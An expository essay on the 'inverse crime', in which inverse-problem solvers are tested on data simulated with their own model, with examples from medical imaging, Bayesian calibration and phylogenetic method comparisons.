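The simulator and the solver share almost everything else, including the equations, viscosity, porosity and pressures. The noise has the normal distribution and variance that the solver assumes. The true permeability field is a random draw from the solver's prior, which sets how smooth the field is, how much it varies and over what distance.

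A shared prior can hide a solver's errors even when there is only one unknown number. Suppose a solver assumes that $x$ has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the measurement is $x$ plus noise with standard deviation 1. Its best estimate is half the measurement, and its 95% interval extends 1.39 to either side. If the tester draws $x$ from this prior, the typical error is 0.71 and the interval contains the truth 95% of the time. If real values of $x$ have a standard deviation of 3, the typical error is 1.58 and the interval contains the truth only 62% of the time. Mesh refinement could not reveal this problem, because the example has no mesh.

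Causon and colleagues report that, once resin had filled the whole mould, the true permeability in their one-dimensional test lay within the solver's intervals. That permeability was drawn from the prior, so correctly computed intervals should contain it at the stated rate on average. The result is good evidence that the computation works, but not that real fibre mats resemble the prior. They mention wrinkles and local deformation as causes of uneven permeability, and a true permeability that included the effect of a long wrinkle would be a harder test.

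The shared prior hardly weakens the paper's main claim, which is about speed. In one dimension, the new method needed 13 runs of the forward model and took 1.4 seconds. The reference sampling method gave similar results but needed 1.28 million runs and took nearly two hours.

A shared prior can also bias a comparison between methods. Helbling simulated small, isolated sources, which suits methods that assume them. Two other standard methods failed to distinguish the surfaces, which Helbling attributes at least partly to the mismatch between their assumptions and the simulated sources. The main simulations also gave the solver the correct width of the active patches. Accuracy fell when the true width was 5 mm and the assumed width was 10 mm, or the reverse.

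Testers can also use knowledge of the correct image when they tune a program. Most reconstruction programs have adjustable settings, such as the amount of smoothing, and *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* describes researchers who choose them by trial and error while knowing what the image should look like. The paper compares the objects used for tuning to a neural network's training set, and considers it unsurprising that the program then reconstructs similar objects well. It recommends blind trials for both real and simulated measurements.

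### Training data

*Data driven regularization by projection* denies committing an inverse crime because its solver learns only from pairs of images and X-ray measurements. The paper's own mathematics, however, shows how much such pairs can tell the solver about the simulator. The solver looks for the combination of training measurements that comes closest to a new measurement $y$. It then applies the same combination to the training images. The paper proves that the result is

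$$u_n = A^{-1}P_n\, y$$

where $A$ is the operator that turns images into measurements, and $P_n$ replaces $y$ with the closest combination of the $n$ training measurements.

The inverse of $A$ appears in this formula even though the solver never computes it directly. If the new image is a combination of the training images and there is no noise, the reconstruction is exact. With enough training images, the examples completely determine the simulator's operator.

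The experiments, on 100 × 100 pixel photographs of faces, fit this reading. Without noise, the reconstructions remained stable up to about 7,000 training images, close to the roughly 7,800 independent pixels in the photographs. With 1% noise, they already oscillated strongly at 5,000 images. Plain inversion behaved similarly in the deblurring experiments, where it was perfect on matched data until noise was added.

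*Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks* (Zhao, Gallo and colleagues, 2015) compares formulas for scoring a network's errors during training. An earlier version, with a slightly different title, defends a possible inverse crime, and the defence is reasonable for comparing formulas. The networks share an architecture and differ only in the formula used to train them, so the simulated data helps them all about equally. The ranking of the formulas could hold on real photographs even if all the scores fell.

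This is not guaranteed, because one formula might suit the simulated noise better than the others. Squared error, for example, is the natural choice for independent Gaussian noise. In these experiments, however, absolute error did better than squared error.

*AdjointFlow* reports the effect of changing the numerical scheme between training and testing. Its network reconstructs an object from scattered waves, starting from a rough image computed with a simple physical formula. The table gives the relative error on test data from three schemes, for three kinds of simulated object. The head phantom is a simple arrangement of shapes that imitates a brain scan.

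| Scheme for the test data | Head phantom | Small triangles | Overlapping squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth order, as in training | 0.379% | 1.108% | 1.143% |
| Sixth order | 0.382% | 1.122% | 1.150% |
| Fourth order | 0.726% | 1.112% | 1.242% |

The error on the head phantom nearly doubled with the fourth-order scheme but stayed well below the 1.323% of the best rival method on matched data. The other errors hardly changed. In a separate test on seismic imaging, the error was 9.7% with either scheme. These results are reassuring because the scattered waves from the eighth- and fourth-order schemes differed by up to 10%. A likely reason is that the rough starting images stayed almost the same.

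The test left out the paper's fourth and most realistic set of objects, which came from real brain scans. That set was by far the most sensitive to noise. Adding 10% noise to the measurements raised the error from 3.4% to 21.6% on the brain scans and from 0.4% to 2.8% on the head phantom. If the network is as sensitive to numerical errors as it is to noise, testing it on the brain scans might have given a much less reassuring result.

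*AdjointFlow* also includes a test on black holes, in which the training and test images both came from generative models, networks that make images similar to those they have learned from. The original training images were not public, so the researchers generated 50,000 new ones. High scores in this test show that the method can recover the kind of black hole that such models produce. A real black hole with an unusual shape could be much harder to recover.

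### Hidden processing

Sometimes researchers do not know that their test data have become easier to reconstruct. Many public collections of MRI scans contain finished images instead of the scanner's raw measurements. To test a reconstruction method, a researcher may compute the Fourier transform of such an image, discard most of the values and treat the rest as measurements from a faster scan. But the software that made the image may have enlarged it by zero-padding (filling in zeros for high frequencies that the scanner never measured).

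If zero-padding has doubled the number of pixels in each direction, three quarters of the values in the Fourier transform are zeros. A researcher who keeps a quarter of all the values appears to have made the scan four times faster. But such tests usually keep more of the low frequencies than of the high ones, so the quarter they keep may include most of what the scanner measured, leaving the solver much less to recover than the researcher thinks.

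In *Implicit data crimes* (2022), Shimron, Tamir and colleagues measured the effect on three established kinds of MRI reconstruction: compressed sensing, dictionary learning and deep learning. The more processing the data had gone through, the lower the measured error was. In some cases the methods appeared to improve by 25% to 48%, although they had not changed. JPEG compression, which removes fine detail from an image, caused a similar bias. Comparing the reconstruction with the archive's image does not expose either problem, because that image has gone through the same processing. To avoid the bias, the tester has to start from the scanner's raw measurements.

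## When testing a method on its own model is the right test

A matched test leaves out model error, but it is still useful for other questions about a method. It can show that several different answers fit the same measurements. Matched data are also best for finding mistakes in a program, because the tester knows what a correct program should return.

### Wirgin's defence

Wirgin answered Colton and Kress's warning about "trivial inversion" with the smallest possible inverse problem, in which one unknown number produces one measurement. The true number is $\varphi$, somewhere between 0 and 1. The solver looks for a number $\varepsilon$ whose predicted measurement equals the simulated one. If the simulator and the solver both use a quadratic model, the solver has to satisfy

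$$a_1\varepsilon + a_2\varepsilon^2 = a_1\varphi + a_2\varphi^2$$

Moving everything to one side and factorising gives $(\varepsilon-\varphi)(a_1 + a_2(\varepsilon+\varphi)) = 0$. One solution is the truth, $\varepsilon = \varphi$. The other is

$$\varepsilon = -\varphi - \frac{a_1}{a_2}$$

With $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = -1$, for example, the second solution is $1 - \varphi$. If the true number is 0.3, the measurement is 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, but 0.7 − 0.49 is also 0.21. No improvement in the instrument or the code can tell 0.3 from 0.7. (With $a_2 = 1$, the second solution would be −1.3, which does no harm because it lies outside the allowed range.)

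Wirgin's other example is physical. A flat wave strikes a flat mirror head-on, and the solver has to work out the mirror's height from the reflected wave. The height affects the measurement only through the factor $e^{-2ik\varphi}$, where $k$ is 2π divided by the wavelength. Moving the mirror by half a wavelength lengthens the wave's round trip by a whole wavelength, which leaves the measurement unchanged. The solutions are therefore

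$$\varepsilon = \varphi + \frac{n\pi}{k}$$

for every whole number $n$, and they lie half a wavelength apart.

If the true height is 0.3 and the wavelength is 0.4, the heights 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 all fit the data perfectly. A second measurement with a wavelength of 0.5 allows only 0.05, 0.3, 0.55 and 0.8, so 0.3 is the only height that fits both. Wirgin recommends two or more frequencies for this reason, but two are not always enough. If the second wavelength were 0.6, a height of 0.9 would also fit both measurements. Researchers can discover this with a matched simulation before they set up the experiment, which supports Wirgin's suggestion that the inverse crime can help them choose their measurements.

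The tester has to look for the extra solutions. A solver that starts its search near the true height will find that height and stop, and the test will look like a complete success. Starting the search from many different heights would reveal the others.

### Accuracy in the test and accuracy in use

Wirgin also considers a solver with "no connection" to the simulator. The data are still quadratic, but the solver's model is linear, $a_1\varepsilon$. It returns

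$$\varepsilon = \varphi + \frac{a_2}{a_1}\varphi^2$$

with a relative error of $|a_2\varphi/a_1|$. For the first set of numbers above, it returns 0.21 instead of 0.3, an error of 30%. It also returns only one answer, so this test gives no hint that 0.7 would fit the data as well as 0.3.

From this, Wirgin concludes that anyone who wants to recover the unknown very accurately should not follow Colton and Kress's advice. But an accurate reconstruction in a test is not the same thing as a test that predicts accuracy on real data. Suppose that the real system is quadratic, with the same coefficients and a true value of 0.3:

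| Simulator | Solver | Error in the test | Error on the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Linear | 0% | 30% |
| Quadratic | Linear | 30% | 30% |
| Quadratic | Quadratic | 0% or 133% | 0% or 133% |

The choice of simulator doesn't change the linear solver's error on the real system. Matching the simulator to the solver only keeps the test from revealing that error. Reducing the error requires a better solver, and even the quadratic solver needs extra information to choose between 0.3 and 0.7.

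Wirgin's formula is therefore a good argument for realistic solvers, but not for matched tests. Wirgin comes close to this view when discussing real measurements. Nobody can commit the inverse crime with those, Wirgin writes, because the model that produced them is unknown, and at best the solver's model closely mimics the physics.

An unconnected simulator does not guarantee a good prediction either. The quadratic simulator predicts the 30% error correctly only because it has the real system's coefficients. If the real $a_2$ were −0.1, the linear solver's error on real data would be 3%, but the test would still predict 30%.

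### Checking the code

*Code verification* means checking that a program does the calculation its author intended. Matched data without noise suit this task because they have an exact answer that the program should find. According to *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms*, developers use failure on such data to diagnose faults in their programs.

The standard can be very strict. Computers usually round numbers at about the sixteenth digit, and the matrix $A$ in the earlier two-number example can magnify relative errors about 400 times. A correct program should therefore recover (1, 1) to about 13 digits. An error in the fourth digit would not matter in practice, but it would clearly indicate a bug.

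This standard applies only if the problem has a unique and stable solution. Siltanen's plain inversion returned no numbers with 128 points because the problem is unstable. The tester also has to switch off any penalty that pulls the answer away from an exact fit, or choose a true object that the penalty favours.

Cam, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Spatiotemporal image reconstruction to enable high-frame-rate dynamic photoacoustic tomography*, tested their method on data simulated from its own model, under the heading "Inverse Crime Validation Study". In photoacoustic tomography, laser pulses make tissue give off ultrasound, from which a computer reconstructs an image. Their method reconstructs a moving object in 3D using a scanner that rotates slowly around it, so each frame of the film has very few measurements. To save time, the program can update the film using only some of the frames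 at a time. There is no proof that this shortcut, combined with the program's other method of acceleration, reaches the right answer.

The researchers therefore simulated a simple, noise-free film of 360 frames and reconstructed it on the same grid with all penalties switched off. The average squared error fell by about 13 orders of magnitude, so the error itself fell to roughly three ten-millionths of its starting size. This happened whether the program used all the frames at once or split them into two or six groups. This is strong evidence that the shortcut works, at least for films this simple.

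For their main simulations, Cam and colleagues added noise and halved the width of the simulator's grid cells to avoid the inverse crime, but they still gave the solver the correct speed of sound. In a final experiment that followed a contrast agent through a real tube, they had to estimate that speed by trying several values and choosing the one that gave the best-looking images. A clearly labelled inverse crime like Cam and colleagues' is useful to readers, especially when more realistic tests follow it, although *EIT Reconstruction Algorithms* recommends keeping inverse crimes out of journal articles.

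Qiao, Redler and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple but Universal Fully Linearized ADMM Algorithm*, call the inverse crime "a tool to validate the correctness" of an inverse problem. Their program reconstructs X-ray images, and they decided in advance that it would pass if the typical error was at most 0.0001, about a fortieth of one grey level. It passed after 4,570 iterations. They conclude that their model of the imaging system, their derivation and their code are all correct. This is reasonable for the derivation and the code, but it does not follow for the model, because the simulator used the same one.

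Shared code can also hide programming mistakes. If a programmer mistypes the last entry of $A$ as 1.10 instead of 1.01, and both the simulator and the solver use that matrix, the test still recovers (1, 1) exactly. Given the correct data, (2, 2.01), the same program returns (1.9, 0.1).

The remedy is to write the simulator separately while keeping the same mathematical model. *Inferring Ancestral Recombination Graphs from Bacterial Genomic Data*, which presents a program for reconstructing the ancestry of bacteria, compares samples from its inference code with those from a direct simulator. The paper describes this as a stringent test because mistakes in two different algorithms are unlikely to produce the same wrong results. Colton and Kress's rule about unconnected algorithms is therefore useful even when the tester deliberately keeps the model the same.

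### Checking the stated uncertainty

Many solvers return a probability distribution instead of a single answer. Exact recovery is the wrong standard for these solvers, and a test on one simulated data set gives little evidence about whether the code is right.

Take the earlier solver for one unknown number, which assumes a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and noise with standard deviation 1. Its 95% interval extends 1.39 to either side of half the measurement. If the truth is 0 and the measurement happens to be 3, the interval runs from 0.11 to 2.89 and misses the truth, although the program is correct. A faulty program that set both variances to 10 instead of 1 would give an interval from −2.9 to 5.9 and appear to have succeeded. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, make the same point with a measurement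 of 2.1. (That is not quite extreme enough, because they understate the width of the correct distribution.)

Repeating the test with the same true value does not solve the problem. The correct program's 95% interval contains the true value 99.4% of the time if that value is always 0, but only 78% if it is always 2. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains that the stated rate holds in general only on average over the prior.

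*Simulation-based calibration*, the procedure that Talts and colleagues propose, therefore uses the solver's own prior as well as its forward model:

1. Draw a true value from the prior.
2. Simulate data from that value.
3. Run the solver on the data and take, say, 99 random draws from the distribution it returns.
4. Count how many of the draws are smaller than the true value.
5. Repeat this many times and plot the counts as a histogram.

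If the program is correct, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so the histogram is roughly flat. Counts that pile up at both ends mean the solver's distributions are too narrow, while counts that pile up in the middle mean they are too wide. A lopsided histogram means the estimates are too high or too low.

Talts and colleagues used the procedure to test INLA, a fast approximate method, on a model of HIV prevalence in Kenya, and found a slight bias. They judged the approximation good enough for Kenya, where prevalence was around 5.4%, but not for a country like Australia, where it was 0.1% and a similar survey would find too few cases.

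*How to Validate a Bayesian Evolutionary Model* (Mendes, Bouckaert and colleagues, 2024) recommends this test for programs that reconstruct evolution, along with a simpler one that counts how many intervals contain the truth. With 100 simulations, a correct program's 95% intervals contain the truth 95 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so a result from 90 to 99 is a pass. This is a fairly weak test, because a faulty program whose intervals contain the truth only 90% of the time would still pass more than half the time. With 500 simulations, the passing range is 465 to 484, and the same faulty program would pass less than 2% of the time.

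They first recommend checking the simulator against known formulas. For example, in a simple model where each species splits at a constant rate, the average age of a tree with four species is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 1.08, divided by that rate.

Their example combines this model of splitting with a trait, such as body size, that changes randomly along the branches. When the simulator and the solver used the same model, the estimates of both the splitting rate and the trait's rate of change passed. They then gave the solver a prior that put the splitting rate about 3.5 times too high. None of the 100 intervals for the splitting rate contained the true value, and only 70 of the 100 for the trait's rate of change did. The code had not changed, so a mismatch between simulator and solver can make a test of the code misleading, even if it would make a test of real performance more informative.

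In a third case, they threw away about 90% of the simulated trees and kept only those with 100 to 200 species. The solver did not account for this selection. It still passed the interval test, but the histogram showed that it underestimated the trait's rate of change.

A program that ignores the data and always returns the prior will pass both tests, because the true values are drawn from that prior. Mendes and colleagues warn that bugs can go unnoticed when the data are too uninformative to move the estimates away from the prior, and they recommend simulating enough data to do so. Plotting the estimates against the true values would also expose a program that ignores the data.

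### What failure and success mean

If a method cannot recover the truth when its assumptions hold exactly, it has a problem that more realistic data are unlikely to fix. Success on matched data is less informative, because it shows only that the method works if its model is true. Talts and colleagues acknowledge this limit, saying that their procedure checks the computation but cannot show that the model is rich enough to capture the truth.

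Earlier papers had claimed that convolutional neural networks, a standard kind of network for images, could solve the problem of reconstructing X-ray scans from unusually few angles. *Do CNNs solve the CT inverse problem?* (Sidky, Lorente and colleagues, 2020) reports an informative failure of one published network design, tested on simulated breast scans. Each image had 512 × 512 pixels, but the scan supplied only a quarter as many measurements, so a unique solution required further information about the images. The simulated breasts had large uniform areas with few edges, and the network could learn this from about 3,200 training examples. The data had no noise.

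The network's images looked accurate, but on a test image the typical error was about 3% of the contrast between the two kinds of tissue, and the error at the worst pixel was as large as the contrast. Even on an image from the training set, the typical error was about 2%.

A method can fail on matched data because the code is wrong, the method does not invert the model, or the data does not determine the answer. To rule out the last possibility, Sidky and colleagues gave the same data to a classical method, which selects the image with the smallest total change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. Its typical error was less than two millionths of the contrast. The data therefore contained enough information to recover the image, which the network had failed to do.

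This result counts against the claim that these networks had solved the problem, but it covers only one network design, trained in one way. It also does not show that the classical method would do better on patients, because the simulated breasts fit that method's assumptions perfectly and its forward model had produced the data. Sidky and colleagues accept that networks may still be useful in medical imaging, if researchers test them on the specific task they are meant for.

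Sidky and colleagues consider an inverse problem solved when a method recovers the answer exactly from matched data. How the method handles more realistic data is then a question of stability, meaning how far a given discrepancy in the data can move the answer. In the two-number example, inverting $A$ can magnify a discrepancy about 200 times, so a model error of 0.01 in the data can move the answer by up to 2. Reporting this magnification along with the perfect matched result would give users fair warning, though they would still need some idea of the size of the model error.

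Treating the matched result as the best a method can achieve is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it does not always hold. In the two-number example, with medium noise, the solver that ignored the model error did better on the real system than in the matched test. A similar argument, that the matched result is an upper limit, is used to defend artificial benchmarks for sparse autoencoders, which are tools for finding concepts inside neural networks.

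### Verification, evaluation and validation

Mendes and colleagues use "validation" to mean checking that a program correctly implements its model. Other biologists use the word for something much more demanding. Lotterhos, Fitzpatrick and Blackmon (2022), in *Simulation Tests of Methods in Evolution, Ecology, and Systematics*, distinguish three activities:

- *Verification* checks that a program correctly implements its equations.
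- *Evaluation* measures how well a method performs on data with a known truth, ideally including data from other processes that might mislead it.
- *Validation* gathers evidence that a method is good enough for a particular real use, by criteria fixed in advance.

In this terminology, simulations that follow a method's own assumptions provide only verification. Even the best method in an evaluation may fail validation, because all the available methods may be too inaccurate for the purpose.

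Lotterhos and colleagues give the example of FDIST, a program that searches for genes involved in adaptation to local conditions. Biologists widely used it and an extension for about 15 years. Then evaluations beginning in 2010 simulated more realistic population histories and found that the method often picked out genes unrelated to adaptation.

A method can pass verification and still be unsuitable for its intended use. This has happened in species delimitation, which means deciding which populations count as separate species. A popular family of methods uses the multispecies coalescent, a model of how the ancestry of genes fits inside a branching tree of populations. The Molecular Ecologist's *False detection of “true” species under the multi-species coalescent model* (2017) describes simulations by Sukumaran and Knowles in which such a method counted the separate lineages correctly but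 reported too many species.

Leaché, Zhu and colleagues confirmed the result and explained it mathematically in *The Spectre of Too Many Species* (2018). In the simulations, some splits produced new species and others only new populations of the same species, but this difference had no effect on the simulated DNA, so no method could have recovered it from those data. The program estimated the number of lineages, as its model required, but many users wanted the number of species.

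Real organisms show a similar pattern. Hausdorf (2025), in *Species Delimitation Using Genomic Data*, applied two coalescent-based methods to genetic data from four well-studied groups. Both methods over-split all four groups, dividing them into far more species than the current classification recognises, though some of the extra species could be real because that classification rests on expert judgement.

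## Phylogenetics: the method that matches the simulator tends to win

Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees almost never know the true tree, so they too test their methods on simulated data. For decades they have argued whether these tests simply favor the method that shares the simulator's assumptions.

The data are usually an *alignment*, a table of related DNA or protein sequences with one row per species. Biologists assume that the letters in a column descend from a single position in an ancestor's sequence. A column can also hold an anatomical character, such as whether each species has horns.

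Much of the argument concerns two methods, which Sober defines in *The Contest Between Parsimony and Likelihood*. *Maximum parsimony* chooses the tree that needs the fewest changes to produce the observed characters. *Maximum likelihood* chooses the tree that gives those characters the highest probability. Likelihood therefore needs a *substitution model*, a probability model of how characters change along the branches. For each possible tree, the program finds the branch lengths that make the data most probable, then compares the trees. Parsimony needs no explicit model, which its supporters consider an advantage.

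### Felsenstein's four species

Felsenstein (1978) settled an open question by proving, in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, that parsimony will not always find the right tree, however much data it has. One of his examples has four species and characters with two states, 0 and 1. In the true tree, A and B join one end of an internal branch, and C and D join the other. A character changes with probability $p$ on the branches to A and C, and with probability $q$ on the other three branches.

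Parsimony can use only the characters that divide the species two against two. If A alone differs from the rest, every tree needs exactly one change. If A and B share one state while C and D share the other, the true tree needs one change and the other trees need two.

With $p$ = 0.4 and $q$ = 0.1, Felsenstein's equations give these probabilities:

| Species that share a state | Tree supported | Probability |
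|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | The true tree | 0.068 |
| A with C, B with D | A tree that joins the long branches | 0.124 |
| A with D, B with C | The third possible tree | 0.052 |

The misleading pattern in the second row mostly arises when a character happens to change on both long branches and nowhere else, which has a probability of 0.4² × 0.9³, or 0.117. The real evidence for the true tree is a change on the internal branch alone, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.6² × 0.9², or 0.029.

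With 100 characters, parsimony may still find the true tree by luck. With 1,000, about 124 characters support the wrong tree and 68 the true one, so such luck is very rare. More data make parsimony more certain of the wrong answer. As long as $q$ is below one half, this happens whenever

$$p^2 > q(1-q)$$

In the example, 0.16 is greater than 0.09. Parsimony would converge on the true tree if $p$ were below 0.3, or if all changes were rare enough. If $p$ is always four times $q$, for instance, it converges on the true tree as long as $q$ is below 1/17, or about 0.06.

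Likelihood with the correct model avoids the mistake because it uses all the characters. A alone differs from the other species in 18% of characters, and B alone in 6%, which indicates that A's branch is longer. Two species on long branches often share a state by chance, so matches between A and C count for little under the model. Overall, A agrees with B in 58% of characters and with C in 52%. With enough data, the true tree fits these frequencies better than any other.

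This is a matched test done with algebra. Felsenstein recognised its weakness, writing that systematists would hardly ever have a model of evolution they could believe. He thought parsimony might still prove robust, because it works when coincidental changes are rare, but argued that biologists should consider all their methods "guilty until proven innocent".

### A matched method that failed

Felsenstein's result about likelihood holds as the data grow without limit, but real alignments are finite. Kück, Mayer and colleagues (2012), in *Long Branch Effects Distort Maximum Likelihood Phylogenies in Simulations*, looked for trees on which likelihood would fail even with the correct model. They used two trees of 11 species and varied the lengths of certain branches. They simulated DNA under the Jukes–Cantor model, in which every base is equally likely to change into any other. They kept 30%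 of positions fixed, and the rates at the others followed a gamma distribution. For each combination of branch lengths, they simulated 100 alignments and counted how often likelihood found the true tree.

The first tree had two long branches that each led to a single species, as in Felsenstein's example. With 10,000 positions and a very short internal branch, the program often put one of these species in the wrong place. With 100,000 positions and the true model settings, it got nearly all the trees right.

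The second tree had its two long branches in the interior, with two species between them separated by a very short branch. When the long branches were long enough, most of the reconstructed trees wrongly grouped the two middle species as each other's closest relatives, even with 100,000 positions. Both species had kept many ancestral letters that the more distant species had lost. The mistake would have been hard to notice in real data, because the wrong trees had almost the same likelihood as the right ones.

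Kück and colleagues attribute the failure partly to too little data, and suggest that the program might need millions of positions. But the program's model was also not quite correct, because it used four rates to approximate the continuous gamma distribution from which the simulator drew its rates. The proofs that likelihood converges on the true tree do not cover this approximation, so even unlimited data might not help. Either way, the failure is informative because the model matched the simulated data more closely than it could match any real data set.

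### Morrison's objection

However, methods that match the simulator usually do well, and Morrison argues in a blog post, *Do biologists over-interpret computer simulations?* (2015), that biologists draw the wrong conclusion from this. According to Morrison, the method closest to the simulation model "will almost always do best", whatever the model is.

The post's main example comes from elementary statistics. The *t*-test compares two groups assuming normally distributed data, while the Mann–Whitney test uses only the ranks of the data. On simulated normal data, Morrison scores the *t*-test at 100% and the Mann–Whitney test at about 95%. (These numbers make most sense as relative efficiency, since neither test detects every real difference.) Anyone who simulates normal data already knows that the *t*-test will win, so the simulation shows only by how much. Similarly, a biologist who simulates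 sequences with a likelihood model should expect likelihood to beat parsimony. If simulated alignment gaps are always multiples of three in length, an alignment program that assumes such gaps should win too.

The size of the difference between methods can matter a great deal, so Morrison overstates the case in concluding that we learn nothing from these tests about which method to use. The Mann–Whitney test's 5% loss is small, and the test also works on data that are not normal, so a cautious researcher might reasonably choose it. Converging on the wrong tree is a much more serious failure. But Morrison's objection is strong when biologists care only about which method ranked first, because a different simulator can change the order.

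### When rates shift

Kolaczkowski and Thornton (2004), in *Performance of maximum parsimony and likelihood phylogenetics when evolution is heterogeneous*, pointed out that the simulations favouring likelihood had mostly used the same process at every position. In real genes, a position can evolve quickly in one lineage and slowly in another, and the pattern can differ between positions. Biologists call this *heterotachy*. When Kolaczkowski and Thornton simulated heterotachy, parsimony did substantially better than likelihood over a wide range of conditions.

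Their simulator used Felsenstein's four-species tree with two sets of branch lengths. At half of the positions, A and C had long branches and B and D had short ones, while at the other half B and D had the long branches and A and C the short ones. The standard likelihood program assumed one set of branch lengths for the whole alignment.

In the two-state example, suppose that A and C have the long branches for half of the characters, and B and D for the other half. The probabilities of 0.068, 0.124 and 0.052 stay the same, because exchanging A with B and C with D leaves each of the three patterns unchanged. Parsimony therefore makes the same mistake as before. But each species now differs from the other three in 12% of characters, so all four branches appear equally long, and A agrees with C in 64% of characters but with B in only 58%, so likelihood now chooses the wrong tree too. Kolaczkowski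 and Thornton found that likelihood did worse than parsimony with the four letters of DNA.

Two of the several replies published in 2005 changed the proportion of positions that followed each set of branch lengths. Gaucher and Miyamoto (2005), in *A call for likelihood phylogenetics*, simulated 200 alignments of 10,000 bases for each condition and counted how often each method found the true tree. Parsimony did better with a 50:50 split, the methods were about equal at 70:30, and likelihood did better from 80:20 onwards.

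Gadagkar and Kumar (2005), in *Maximum Likelihood Outperforms Maximum Parsimony Even When Evolutionary Rates Are Heterotachous*, measured accuracy on a finer scale, using the shortest internal branch that let a method find the true tree half of the time. Parsimony needed a branch of about 0.22 substitutions per position however the positions were divided between the two patterns, as the symmetry in the two-state example would suggest. It beat likelihood only when each pattern had between 32% and 68% of the positions.

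Gadagkar and Kumar conclude that likelihood wins in more than 60% of cases. These cases are simulator settings, and real genes may not be spread evenly over all possible splits. Gadagkar and Kumar also report that likelihood was three times as accurate when the internal branch was 0.21 long, but this is just below the length that parsimony needed, so the comparison is especially unfavorable to parsimony.

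Spencer, Susko and Roger (2005), in *Likelihood, Parsimony, and Heterogeneous Evolution*, argue that the 2004 result holds only in a special case. They also found and corrected a mistake in Kolaczkowski and Thornton's more flexible likelihood method, which allows several sets of branch lengths. The corrected method did much better than parsimony on the kind of data where standard likelihood had failed. Morrison would have predicted this, because the corrected method also matched the simulator more closely.

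The most useful reply came from Philippe, Zhou and colleagues (2005), in *Heterotachy and long-branch attraction in phylogenetics*, because they also estimated how strong the shifts are in real proteins. They objected that the 50:50 simulations unrealistically gave every species the same average rate of evolution. In their own simulator, A and C evolved faster than B and D on average, and a number τ set how much the rates shifted between the two halves of the alignment. At τ = 0.5, a branch was three times as long in one half as in the other, and at τ = 0.9 it was 19 times as long. The table gives the internal branch length (shorter is better) that each method needed to find the true tree half the time when A and C evolved 4.5 times as fast as B and D.

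| Strength of the shift (τ) | Likelihood | Parsimony |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 0 | 0.126 |
| 0.5 | 0.068 | 0.146 |
| 0.9 | 0.196 | 0.188 |

In several large sets of real proteins, the average τ was about 0.17, well within the range where likelihood did better. This is a good reason to prefer likelihood for such data. However, Philippe and colleagues cite the estimate as unpublished, and it assumes that real proteins have only two sets of branch lengths, as in their simulator.

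They also found that parsimony did better when the two long branches really were neighbours. In the two-state example, suppose A and B have the long branches. Then 14.9% of characters support the true tree, and 4.3% support each of the others. But if the internal branch had zero length, so that no grouping was correct, 13.3% of characters would still group A with B. Parsimony gets the right answer here mainly because it is biased towards grouping long branches together.

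### The dispute over anatomy

Most extinct species have left no DNA, so palaeontologists build trees from anatomical characters. Many still use parsimony. The main alternative is the Mk model, which extends the Jukes–Cantor model to characters with any number of states and makes every change between states equally likely. Biologists usually apply it with a Bayesian program, which combines the likelihood with a prior and returns a large sample of plausible trees. They often summarise the sample by keeping only the groups that appear in more than half of the trees.

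Wright and Hillis (2014), in *Bayesian Analysis Using a Simple Likelihood Model Outperforms Parsimony*, simulated two-state characters on a tree of 75 species, in data sets of 350 or 1,000 characters. They used a two-state version of the Jukes–Cantor model, which is essentially Mk, and drew the rates from a gamma distribution. They measured error by the Robinson–Foulds distance between the true and estimated trees. Each internal branch divides the species into two groups, and the distance counts the divisions that appear in only one of the two trees.

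At the lowest rates of change, both methods got nearly one branch in five wrong. As the rate rose, the Bayesian method increasingly did better, especially when many characters were missing, as they often are in fossils. But Wright and Hillis did not test a model that differed from the simulator's, so their result is a good example of Morrison's point.

In *Uncertain-tree* (2017), Puttick, O'Reilly and colleagues tried to avoid this bias. They used a DNA model with unequal base frequencies so that it would not reduce to Mk, and selected data sets with about as much repeated and reversed change as real ones. They simulated 6,000 data sets on two trees of 32 species, one perfectly symmetrical and the other with species branching off one at a time. The table gives the average Robinson–Foulds distance from the true tree (maximum 58). "Implied weights" is a version of parsimony that gives less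 weight to characters that change often.

| True tree and number of characters | Bayesian Mk | Likelihood Mk | Parsimony, equal weights | Parsimony, implied weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetrical, 100 | 28.1 | 45.8 | 34.9 | 37.9 |
| Asymmetrical, 350 | 19.2 | 26.5 | 26.6 | 29.2 |
| Asymmetrical, 1,000 | 9.3 | 11.9 | 17.8 | 19.2 |
| Symmetrical, 100 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 8.1 | 9.3 |
| Symmetrical, 350 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
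| Symmetrical, 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Puttick and colleagues recommend the Bayesian method and call likelihood the least accurate. Their results don't clearly support the claim about likelihood, which easily beat both kinds of parsimony on the asymmetrical tree with 1,000 characters.

The simulator may also have been closer to Mk than they intended. To make the two-state characters, which were 55% of the total, they merged A with G and C with T. The base frequencies were 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. If these are in the usual order of A, C, G and T, each pair has a combined frequency of 0.5, and the merged characters follow the Mk model exactly.

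The model cannot explain the whole Bayesian advantage, because the likelihood program also used Mk and did much worse with 100 characters. The measure of accuracy matters too. A wrong group adds two to the Robinson–Foulds distance, one for the false group and one for the true group it replaces, while leaving the group out adds only one. Including a group therefore reduces the expected distance only if the group is more than 50% likely to be right. The Bayesian summary includes only groups that pass this threshold, whereas a program that returns a single, fully resolved tree includes groups even when they fall below it.

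Such caution can be valuable, but it leaves questions open. When Puttick and colleagues reanalysed data on *Kulindroplax*, a fossil usually considered a mollusc, likelihood and both kinds of parsimony placed it among the living groups of molluscs, but the Bayesian tree did not settle whether it was a mollusc.

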